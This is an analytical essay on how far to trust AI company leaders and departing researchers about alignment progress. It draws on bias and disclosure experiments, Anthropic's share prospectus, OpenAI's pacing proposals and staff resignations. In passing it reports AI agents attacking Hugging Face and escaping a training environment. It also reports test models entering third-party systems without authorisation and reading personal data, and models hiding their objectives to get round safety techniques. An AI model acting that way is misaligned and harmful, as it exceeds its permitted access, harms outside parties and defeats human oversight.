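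Michaely and Womack found 214 buy recommendations for 391 companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991. Analysts at the lead underwriter made 112 of them, and analysts elsewhere made 102. Over the following year, the underwriters' picks did 5.3 percentage points worse than companies of similar size, while the other analysts' picks did 13.1 points better. Twelve of the 14 largest underwriters did better when recommending other banks' clients than their own, so differences in skill don't explain the gap. When both kinds of recommendation were included in an analysis of two-year returns, a "buy" from an outside analyst was associated with returns about 30 points higher, while a "buy" from the underwriter made no statistically significant difference. The underwriters' advice therefore seems to have had a ratio close to 1, despite their access.

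Investors apparently saw only part of this. Prices rose by 2.7% when an underwriter said "buy" and by 4.4% when someone else did. That difference could be chance, and it was in any case much too small to reflect what happened later. Bad news from analysts was rare and moved prices more. Only about 1% of the recommendations were to sell, and none of those came from an underwriter. A new "buy" raised the price by 3.5% on average, and withdrawing one lowered it by 12.7%, though some withdrawals probably came alongside other bad news.

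It is much less clear whether the underwriters' analysts were sincere. A company may choose a bank because the bank's analysts already think highly of it, and analysts may grow attached to a company they helped to sell. When Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals, 23 chose deliberate favouritism over honest enthusiasm as the explanation. Those 23 included 10 of the 13 investment bankers, whose answer Michaely and Womack describe as counter to their self-interest. The answer does go against the interests of bankers as a group, but each banker risked almost nothing by giving it in a questionnaire. The survey also didn't offer attachment as an answer.

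### Sincere bias and disclosed bias

Experiments can separate these explanations, because the experimenter decides which interest each person has. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a road accident and randomly assigned each to be the plaintiff or the defendant. Before negotiating, the students guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a reward for getting close. The judge had awarded $30,560, and the plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants'. Random assignment rules out selection, and the reward gave everyone a reason to guess honestly, so most of the gap was probably sincere.

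These were students with a role in a class exercise. Real careers presumably bias people more, and professionals don't seem immune. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, report a similar bias in a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. They attribute it to people evaluating information selectively.

In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected their opponent to show it but not themselves. Asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. It cut the gap to $4,676, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. An AI researcher who says "I know I have a conflict of interest" may therefore have done little to correct for it. One who has seriously worked through the objections to their own view, as Leike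 did in part when he wrote about hard fuzzy tasks, has probably done more.

Telling the listener about a conflict can backfire too. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in an article that shares its title with Cain's dissertation, had students estimate the value of coins in six jars. Some students acted as advisers and examined each jar closely. The others saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and made a guess. The experimenters always paid the guessers for accuracy, but they paid some advisers for accurate guesses and others for high ones. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the dissertation gives these results for 147 students:

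| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accurate guesses | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's own estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guesser's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the guessers knew about the conflict. The guessers discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had gone up by $4. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) suggest in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* that advisers may exaggerate more to make up for the discount they expect, and may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

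Most of the exaggeration here was deliberate, since the advisers suggested figures well above their own estimates. Those estimates were also slightly higher when advisers gained from high guesses. Cain thinks some advisers may have partly come to believe their own exaggerations, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

In the experiment, an undisclosed conflict did the guessers no harm, because people tended to underestimate the jars and inflated advice happened to move their guesses closer to the truth. Cain and his co-authors ran a second experiment with 261 people on estimating house prices, a task people were better at. The four houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000. Those with a conflict suggested $236,137 when it was undisclosed and $255,394 when they had to disclose it.

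Researchers still disagree about how far this applies outside the laboratory. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make things worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) accept that some experiments find benefits but argue that disclosure works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose.

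Leaders of AI companies are always in something like the disclosed condition, because everyone knows their companies sell AI. Listeners may think they have allowed for this and still not have allowed for it enough. Numbers are especially hard to disregard. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Their answers shifted strongly towards the suggested figure, and a warning that it came from someone trying to push their answer up or down made no significant difference. Someone who has just heard that the chance of extinction is 90%, or 10%, may have the same trouble disregarding the number, even if they don't trust its source.

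### Verdicts with nothing to score them against

Michaely and Womack could measure the underwriters' bias because they had a year of share prices to check the recommendations against. The other experimenters could check statements against a judge's award or the contents of a jar of coins. Nobody has an equivalent for verdicts on aligning superintelligence, so these studies are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. An AI executive's reassurance is not necessarily worthless just because an underwriter's "buy" was.

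Cochrane's method only requires a comparison group, but its results would be hard to interpret for alignment. One could check whether insiders are more hopeful than outsiders about the same models. However, insiders have also seen more, so a gap might come from what they know as well as from what they stand to gain. Returns showed which mattered more with stocks, but with alignment both explanations would fit the gap equally well until some of the predictions could be checked.

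The lack of outcomes affects speakers too. Analysts' pay depended partly on their reputation with investors, who could see how the shares had done, yet the underwriters' recommendations were still biased. Someone who gives a verdict on superintelligence may wait years for a comparable correction, which leaves more room for exaggeration and for sincere views to drift.

It was obvious which way an underwriter's interests would bias a statement, but people disagree about how speakers' interests bias statements about AI. Correcting in the wrong direction is worse than not correcting at all. If a speaker understates the chance of success by five percentage points, and a listener assumes the speaker is overselling and subtracts another five, the listener's estimate will be ten points too low.

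## Company leaders and the two directions of commercial pressure

People who distrust the leaders of AI companies disagree about which way the leaders' statements are biased. Some think leaders play the danger down, because customers, investors and regulators all like a product that is under control. Others think leaders play it up, because customers and investors will pay more for a technology that seems powerful enough to end civilisation. Anyone weighing a verdict from Dario Amodei of Anthropic or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, needs some idea of which view is closer to the truth.

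### What reassurance and alarm each predict

The reassurance hypothesis is that leaders gain by appearing to have alignment under control. A bank won't buy a model it expects to lie, an investor doesn't want shares in a company that causes a disaster, and a legislator who thinks the companies are coping has less reason to intervene. If this is right, we would expect leaders to sound calmer than researchers with nothing to sell, calmer still in front of investors, and calmer as their companies grow. We would also expect them to admit problems mostly after an incident has made them public.

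The alarm hypothesis is that leaders gain by frightening people. The blogger Scott Alexander describes three versions of it in Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), in order to reject them all:

- Warnings advertise power, because anything smart enough to kill everyone is smart enough to do office work. Leaders should then warn loudest in front of investors and customers, and dwell on what their models can do more than on their own failures to control them.
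- Warnings distract, because newspaper space that goes to extinction can't go to plagiarism or water use. Leaders should then say little about present harms.
- Warnings bring in rules that favour a few big companies and shut out the rest, which is a form of regulatory capture. Leaders should then ask for strict rules early, of a kind they could easily live with themselves.

The two hypotheses about commercial pressure make different predictions, so a leader's statements can be evidence for one over the other. Suppose the reassurance hypothesis gives a 90% chance that a leader will say "on track", and the alarm hypothesis gives 10%. Hearing "on track" then multiplies the odds in favour of reassurance by nine. This evidence is lost if a listener applies whichever hypothesis suits the latest statement and concludes that Altman is selling AI whether he sounds cheerful or frightened. A theory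 that leaders say whatever is profitable, without specifying in advance what that is, has to give something like 50% to each statement. Nothing a leader says can count much against it, and it can't tell a listener whether to adjust a verdict up or down.

An account of commercial pressure works better if it specifies the audience, since leaders might alarm the public and reassure investors, or the reverse. Anthropic's statements in the autumn of 2026 came close to a test of this, because the company addressed both audiences on the same subject within about three months.

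### Three essays and a share prospectus

In January 2026 Amodei was worried but opposed drastic action. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he warned against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. He wanted limited rules while people learned more. He thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually make sense, but said it would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

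In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei also ranks AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, which he admits is "somewhat awkward" for him to say. The passage does advertise the companies' power, since it lists the data centres, expertise and users they control. It fits regulatory capture much less well, because Amodei is inviting governments to restrain the companies that have the most of those things.

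Quartz says the essay may be sincere but calls its timing "marketing-grade", since Anthropic released an update to Claude the same day. This is weak evidence, because a company that updates its product often will have an update close to almost any date.

By September Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down, and he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (a process called recursive self-improvement). The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He had said in January that he was waiting for this sort of evidence. That counts in his favour, because people who are fitting reasons to a convenient conclusion don't usually say eight months ahead what evidence would change their minds.

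His main example came from a competitor, which is a bit less flattering, though he added that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic too. He also had his own staff to consider. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counts 1,224 employees of leading AI companies who signed a letter calling for the ability to pace AI development, which both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed.

Staff matter commercially, and Amodei is open about it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. A leader can therefore gain from sounding worried because it helps to hire worried people, whatever its effect on customers or regulators. None of Alexander's three versions covers this, and it may matter more than any of them for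 a company that competes mainly for researchers.

Readers who already knew about the Hugging Face attack learn little from Amodei's alarm at it. His essay's account of how fast things were moving inside the companies deserves more weight, because that information was harder to get elsewhere.

In October Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus, which a company must file before it first sells shares to the public in the United States. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, against 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives the length of Anthropic's risk factors as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

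Some of the wording is startling for a share offer. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", where existential means threatening human survival. Other passages come close to a verdict on pace:

- Ortutay quotes a warning that AI, now that it contributes to Anthropic's own research, could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".
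- Mills quotes another that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Anthropic connects this to its need to have the best models.
- Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. Anthropic says its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result".

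Amodei had written almost the same thing in September, that recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. He gave it then as a reason to demand that companies slow down, whereas Anthropic uses it in the prospectus to warn that its business could suffer.

### How much a legal warning is worth

In September, before the filing, a columnist wondered in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how lawyers would word the end of civilisation as a risk factor. Around the same time, The State of AI argued that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss because doing so set the company apart as careful, whereas risk factors carry legal liability.

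Liability does make the prospectus more reliable on facts, because a false statement could be expensive. Anthropic disclosed, for example, that four of its models got into real third-party systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. Mills describes one case in which a model found a password, gained administrator access, changed settings and accessed somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

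Investors are far more likely to sue over a risk a company left out than over one it disclosed. A careful lawyer would therefore include the warning that "capabilities may outrun safety measures" if Anthropic's leaders thought the chance was 90%, and would probably include it at 5%, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The statement that models have become better at hiding their objectives is more informative because it describes something that has already happened.

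Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot". He complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering matter. Nolan quotes the filing as acknowledging that concern about existential risk exists even "within our organization", which fits Mowshowitz's complaint. The wording is mild given that the company's chief executive puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10–25%.

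Mills reaches nearly the opposite conclusion and calls the filing "an unusually candid warning". He compares Anthropic with other companies going public, none of which in modern history had gone so far, while Mowshowitz compares the filing with what Anthropic's people say elsewhere. Mowshowitz's comparison is better for testing whether leaders change their message to suit the audience, because it keeps the speaker the same. But he already believed the danger was severe when he read the filing, so "quite a lot" may partly reflect how far the filing is from his own view.

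Mowshowitz says Anthropic tells investors that its core plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that rivals will beat it if it fails. In September Amodei said that companies should pursue this process "very carefully, if at all", and in November he proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These positions can be consistent, since a company might sincerely want a limit on everyone and still refuse to follow it alone. But an investor and a newspaper reader would get quite different ideas of what Anthropic wants to do.

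Anthropic seems to have toned down its alarm in the prospectus, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that alarm is mainly a way to attract investors. The founders' letter does draw on danger somewhat, describing AI as powerful enough to do harm as well as good and presenting the company as a response. Ortutay calls the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point. But this pitch pairs the risk with a responsible company, which is closer to reassurance than to alarm.

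Investors also have reasons to dislike safety commitments. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might discount the stock because Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, has to balance shareholders' interests against humanity's. According to Nolan, President Trump had already told federal agencies, a large customer, to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance. The dispute shows that a reputation for scruples can lose a company business, although it was about how people use AI rather than the pace of alignment.

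The claim that warnings about loss of control are meant to distract from present harms is even weaker, because someone with that aim would be unlikely to keep listing those harms. Amodei's essays discuss cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption alongside loss of control, and the prospectus adds disinformation and public opposition to data centres.

Regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. In January Amodei wanted rules that imposed the least burden necessary, which is not what the theory predicts. His November list is more demanding: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and pacing. Most of these requirements would fall on frontier companies, including Anthropic. On the other hand, competition is expensive, and the companies might all be glad to slow down together. Amodei says coordinated pacing would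 provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But Mills reports that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, some of it in minimum payments that it owes regardless of demand, so a slowdown that cut its growth could hurt it badly.

In all three essays, from January to November, Amodei maintains that Anthropic should keep building powerful AI, which its business depends on. In the November essay, he calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He may be right. But a listener should be more careful with "this can go well if we build it" than with "this is going too fast", because commercial pressure gives company leaders a much stronger incentive to say the first.

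### Altman and OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman's public position has moved further than Amodei's. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In late 2023 he told an interviewer that he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and his long blog post on AI's future in September 2024 did not mention extinction. In June 2026 OpenAI still described itself as optimistic, though "clear-eyed about the risks". Under the reassurance hypothesis, we would expect this shift from the head of a growing company, but well-behaved chatbots might also have made him sincerely more optimistic.

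In August he warned about concentrated power. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* took his remarks about AI under the control of a few players as a reference to Amodei. He also raised the possibility of AI escaping human control. Worry about a rival's influence is very convenient commercially, so it deserves little weight.

In September, by contrast, Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and that he hoped rivals would do the same, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). A few days later, he publicly supported pacing AI development and said it would have a downside, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after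 an agent escaped its closed training environment.

Then in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies across the industry agree on common limits and not exceed them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches specified milestones. He gave a fairly pessimistic verdict on pace, warning that AI could start speeding up its own development as early as 2027 and that capabilities might then grow faster than monitoring improves.

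The ceilings would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability the model gave to each actual next word)

A model that gave every actual next word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, roughly as if it were choosing blindly among eight words. Lower is better. (In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

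Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but points out that perplexity covers only pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little because nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training. A ceiling on perplexity alone would have allowed all of that progress. Since then pretraining has improved a lot, and OpenAI has an internal model that scores better than anything it has released, so a ceiling today might constrain development, depending on where it was set.

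Nobody has said where that would be. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed up on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, but they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they don't give the first limit, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. As it stands, the piece commits OpenAI to very little.

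The timing suggests other motives. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg, Pachocki's proposal came just after the Democrats won the midterm elections and as Washington prepared for a new fight over AI regulation. A company expecting strict laws might prefer to help write mild ones. But Altman had already backed pacing in September, when he also asked the UN Security Council for shared standards, so the election can't explain how OpenAI's support for pacing began, though it could explain some of the proposal's detail, or lack of detail.

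### Serazio's sales pitch and Alexander's reply

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings about AI help to sell it, "intentional or not". In his account, companies have to sell AI hard because it is extraordinarily expensive, its business model is still speculative and the public doesn't like it. The most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, he argues, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could cause extinction. He adds that similar warnings appeared in an open letter in March 2023, before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

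Serazio objects to Coxon's statement that the talk of extinction "is not a marketing stunt". He doesn't say that the risks are invented, but he argues that a warning can be true and still be good marketing, which seems right.

It is less clear that fear sells. The investment followed the 2023 letter, but so did three years of much better products. Serazio has also studied more than seventy AI commercials, and he reports themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The adverts he mentions offer help with book clubs, fan letters and eulogies. Companies seem to favor reassuring messages when they pay for advertising and can say what they like.

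The rest of the technology industry points the same way. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Their companies prospered from the AI boom without frightening anyone. If extinction were such a good pitch, one would expect more executives to have copied it. (A young company short of money and researchers may need a more dramatic story than Microsoft does, so this isn't conclusive.)

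Alexander goes further than that and calls all the corporate-plot stories "clearly false". He has three premises.

His first is that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. He cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He says neither man was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton worked at Google until 2023. He also lists people who gave up company jobs to warn about AI. If he is right, a company salary isn't needed to explain why somebody fears AI, but salaries could still affect what leaders say. And if outsiders are just as worried, it makes sense to listen to them, and the leaders' warnings add less.

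Alexander's evidence also concerns the chance of catastrophe, not whether safety work is keeping pace. He is defending the claim that fear of catastrophe is widespread, which is weaker than the claim that safety work is falling behind.

The second premise is that the leaders were worried before they had companies. There is good evidence of this for Amodei. In October 2013, when he didn't work in technology, he discussed the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, in a conversation whose transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he hoped organisations working on AI could be made to cooperate on safety, which is close to what he now calls coordination. Anthropic didn't exist at either time, so he can't have invented these beliefs to sell its shares.

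Amodei's early sincerity doesn't make him right, or make his present wording disinterested. Someone can hold a belief for thirteen years and still adjust how strongly he states it, and to whom. His long-held worry is also less informative, since he might well have been worried in 2026 however alignment had gone. His September verdict is still informative because his view that companies must slow down was new. He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, and in January he still wanted only limited rules.

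Alexander's own evidence reflects much less well on Brockman. He quotes an account from *The New Yorker* in which Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired to advise OpenAI on ethics, presented a plan in 2017 for a coalition of AI labs. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and how it could win. Nine years later Brockman co-signed OpenAI's call for shared limits. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but his support can't be attributed to a long record of concern.

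Alexander's third premise is that the plots, if they were real, would be "incredibly dumb". Anthropic's prospectus offers some support for this. It told investors that a serious incident involving any company's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, which companies don't usually try to provoke. But companies do sometimes follow foolish strategies and, more importantly, a commercial bias doesn't have to be a strategy. If worried people are more likely to found a safety-minded company, and their worry helps it attract money and staff, alarm can spread through the industry without anyone planning it.

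This is why the two writers' arguments mostly don't address each other. Alexander refutes a conspiracy, but Serazio's claim doesn't require one, because he qualifies it with "intentional or not." Alexander makes it much harder to believe that Amodei is lying, but he says less about whether the market rewards people who think as Amodei does.

### What leaders have paid for

Since leaders' words are hard to interpret, it helps to look at what they have given up. Roughly from cheapest to dearest:

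| Act | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an essay | Amodei's three in 2026 | Very little |
| Proposing limits for everyone | OpenAI in November | Nothing until rivals agree |
| Publishing internal measurements | OpenAI's perplexity scores | Rivals learn how far ahead or behind it is |
| Letting in outside evaluators | Anthropic since September | Less secrecy, and less control over bad news |
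| Pausing training | OpenAI in September | Time, while rivals carry on |
| Slowing down alone for long | No clear example yet | Possibly the company's place at the frontier |

The middle of the order is debatable. A short pause might hurt a company less than giving evaluators the same access as employees for years, especially if the evaluators find something embarrassing.

As with the bet discussed earlier, a sacrifice is evidence of what someone believes only if it would be harder for someone who privately believed the opposite. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei says they have started work. But this is easiest for a company whose safety work is in good order, so it is some evidence of Anthropic's confidence in its own practices and hardly any evidence that alignment is behind. It will be more useful later, when outsiders can compare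 the evaluators' reports with what Anthropic's leaders have been saying.

OpenAI's pause fits a verdict of "behind" better, because stopping work on a model makes more sense for a company that thinks the model is dangerous. Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it may have set the company back less than that suggests. OpenAI was short of computing power at the time, and Siddiqui reports that it had stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to keep capacity for existing subscribers. Computers not training a new model could presumably serve customers instead. The escape is reason enough to pause, but the shortage would have made the decision easier.

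Publishing the perplexity scores was probably a bigger sacrifice for OpenAI than it looks. Mowshowitz quotes Pachocki as saying that the numbers give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Unlike an essay, they also give outsiders something to check.

No leader has slowed down alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't do so, and although Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead, it is still racing. This is weak evidence that the alarm is fake, though some people treat it as proof, because a sincere leader who expected less careful rivals to take over would also refuse to slow down alone. Suppose a leader who privately thinks alignment is behind would slow down alone with probability 0.1, and one who thinks it is on track never would. Seeing no slowdown then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which lowers a listener's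 probability that the leader thinks alignment is behind from 50% to 47%. Under the same assumptions, seeing a slowdown would raise that probability to 100%.

### The likelihood ratio if alarm pays

The company leader in the earlier example never exaggerated bad news. The leader had a 0.4 probability of saying "not on track" if alignment was behind and a 0.1 probability if it was not, so hearing those words raised a listener's confidence that alignment was behind from 50% to 80%. This increase depended entirely on the leader having nothing to gain from sounding alarmed.

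Suppose instead that alarm is profitable enough for a leader to say "not on track" with probability 0.6 if alignment is not on track and 0.5 if it is. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.2, and the statement moves a listener from 50% to only about 55%.

Those numbers describe a leader who has almost stopped reporting what they think. If their private judgment is right 80% of the time, as before, they would have to say "not on track" about 63% of the time when they believed it and 47% of the time when they didn't. A milder case is a mirror image of the original leader, who always says "not on track" when they believe it, and says it half the time when they don't:

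| What the leader does | Chance alignment is behind after "not on track" | Chance it is behind after "on track" |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes hides bad news | 80% | 40% |
| Sometimes exaggerates bad news | 60% | 20% |
| Mostly says what suits the audience | 55% | 44% |

All three rows start from 50%, and the numbers are illustrative. The listener has to guess which row the leader belongs in, whereas in the cheap-talk model the listener knows which way the speaker leans. The leader's statement also changes that guess.

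Suppose a listener thinks a leader is equally likely to be someone who sometimes hides bad news or someone who mostly says what suits the audience. The chance of hearing "not on track" is then 0.5 if it is true (the average of 0.4 and 0.6) and 0.3 if it is false (the average of 0.1 and 0.5). The ratio is about 1.7, so hearing it leaves the listener 63% confident that it is true. That is below 67.5%, the average of the 80% and 55% for the two kinds of leader, because a leader who says what suits the audience gives bad news more often. Hearing bad news therefore raises the probability that the speaker is this kind of leader from 50% to 69%.

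The record above suggests that hiding bad news is the more common habit when the audience is investors or paying customers. The two habits are much closer to equally common when the audience is the public, legislators and possible recruits, for whom Amodei wrote his essays. A listener who gave the first habit 75% instead of 50% would end up at 69% instead of 63% after hearing "not on track". That difference is small enough that most listeners needn't settle the argument about motives before they use the verdict. The argument would matter more if somebody showed that alarm had won a company customers or a favourable law, but neither Serazio nor Alexander has tried to measure that.

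## Who resigns, who stays and who is heard

Journalists ask chief executives about safety whether or not it is going well. Researchers can spend a whole career without speaking publicly, so people hear mostly from those who choose to. If that choice depends on what they think, the opinions that reach the public will differ from those inside the companies. This is selection on opinion, and it can mislead listeners even if every speaker is honest and well informed.

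An imaginary company has 1,000 researchers, and either 10% or 40% of them are alarmed about the state of alignment. Each alarmed researcher has a 3% chance per year of resigning and saying why in public, and nobody else does this. That gives an average of 3 public resignations a year if 10% are alarmed and 12 if 40% are. Everyone who resigns this way is alarmed in both cases, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help to tell the cases apart. Learning that at least one person resigned in alarm during the year helps only slightly more, because the chance of that is about 95% in the first case and almost 100% in the second.

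The number of resignations is strong evidence of how many researchers are alarmed, but only if we know what share of alarmed researchers resign. If that share is 3%, three resignations are about 140 times as probable at a company where 10% of researchers are alarmed as at one where 40% are. But if the share were only 0.75% at the more alarmed company, both companies would average three resignations, and the count would not help distinguish them. Real rates could easily vary that much, because a researcher whose shares are about to become very valuable has much more reason to delay resigning than one who has already sold them.

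### What a resignation adds

Resignation statements still deserve some weight, though how much depends on the person. People who leave have often seen unreleased models and heard the internal arguments. They may also have given up a lot of money, and they no longer need the company's permission to talk.

Jan Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment until he resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) quotes him saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time. According to The Decoder, he also said that his team had spent months "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

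Leike helped run his team, so he knew how much computing power it got and was likely to resent getting too little. That makes it hard to separate his inside knowledge from his grievance. But OpenAI had promised the team computing power, and The Decoder reports that it apparently didn't keep the promise, so the shortage was probably real regardless of how he felt.

Leike then went to Anthropic, a rival that gains if people think OpenAI is careless, which is a reason for some caution about the tone of his complaint. His move matters less for judging whether alignment is keeping pace, because he was criticizing one company's priorities. Anyone who took his resignation as a verdict on alignment research in general read too much into it. By January 2026 he was more optimistic about alignment than ever, which didn't contradict anything he had said about OpenAI.

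Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, left OpenAI a month before Leike because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can). He refused to sign its exit agreement, which put at risk shares making up about 85% of his family's net worth, so it is hard to argue that he did this for money.

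### Leavers who could not speak

The agreement Kokotajlo refused to sign explains why other people had said so little. According to the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who had seen the document and is quoted in Futurism, it forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke its terms could lose all the equity they had already earned, likely worth millions of dollars.

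Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as admitting, with embarrassment, that the exit documents did contain a provision for doing so, and as saying "i did not know this was happening and i should have". OpenAI also promised to release former staff from the agreements. Kokotajlo presumably kept his shares in the end, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused, so his refusal is still good evidence that he meant what he said.

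Altman's reply doesn't show that the terms had no effect, because a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. This one silenced only critics, since former employees were free to praise OpenAI. Suppose ten critics and ten contented employees leave a company, and eight of the critics sign and say nothing. If everybody else speaks, the public hears from two critics and ten contented leavers, so critics make up 17% of the voices but 50% of the people who left. Selection here makes alarm look less common among researchers than it is, the opposite of its effect in the imaginary company of 1,000.

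A departing employee's silence can be harder to interpret than a company's decision not to publish a test score, from which a listener might learn something. William Saunders, who had worked on the alignment team Leike co-led, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when people asked him why. Outsiders at the time couldn't tell whether such silence came from ordinary discretion or from a contract that its signers couldn't mention.

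The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Nolan notes that most public rebukes from departing staff had been aimed at OpenAI and that Anthropic had largely avoided them. That might mean Anthropic's staff had less to complain about, or that those who left had signed agreements not to criticize the company. A listener would want to know which before taking much comfort from the difference.

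### Coxon's costs and motives

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after a quiet stretch at the company. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that he had worked there for four months and that shares begin to vest after six. Researchers at other companies, particularly Google, had resigned over safety before, but they had worked there for years and their shares had presumably vested. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so staying two more months might have been worth a lot to him.

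Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, which gives him a financial reason to flatter that company, but he was harsher about it than about Anthropic. Nolan quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but feel locked in a race. He has worked at both companies, and his comparison of them is probably the part of his statement least explained by self-interest.

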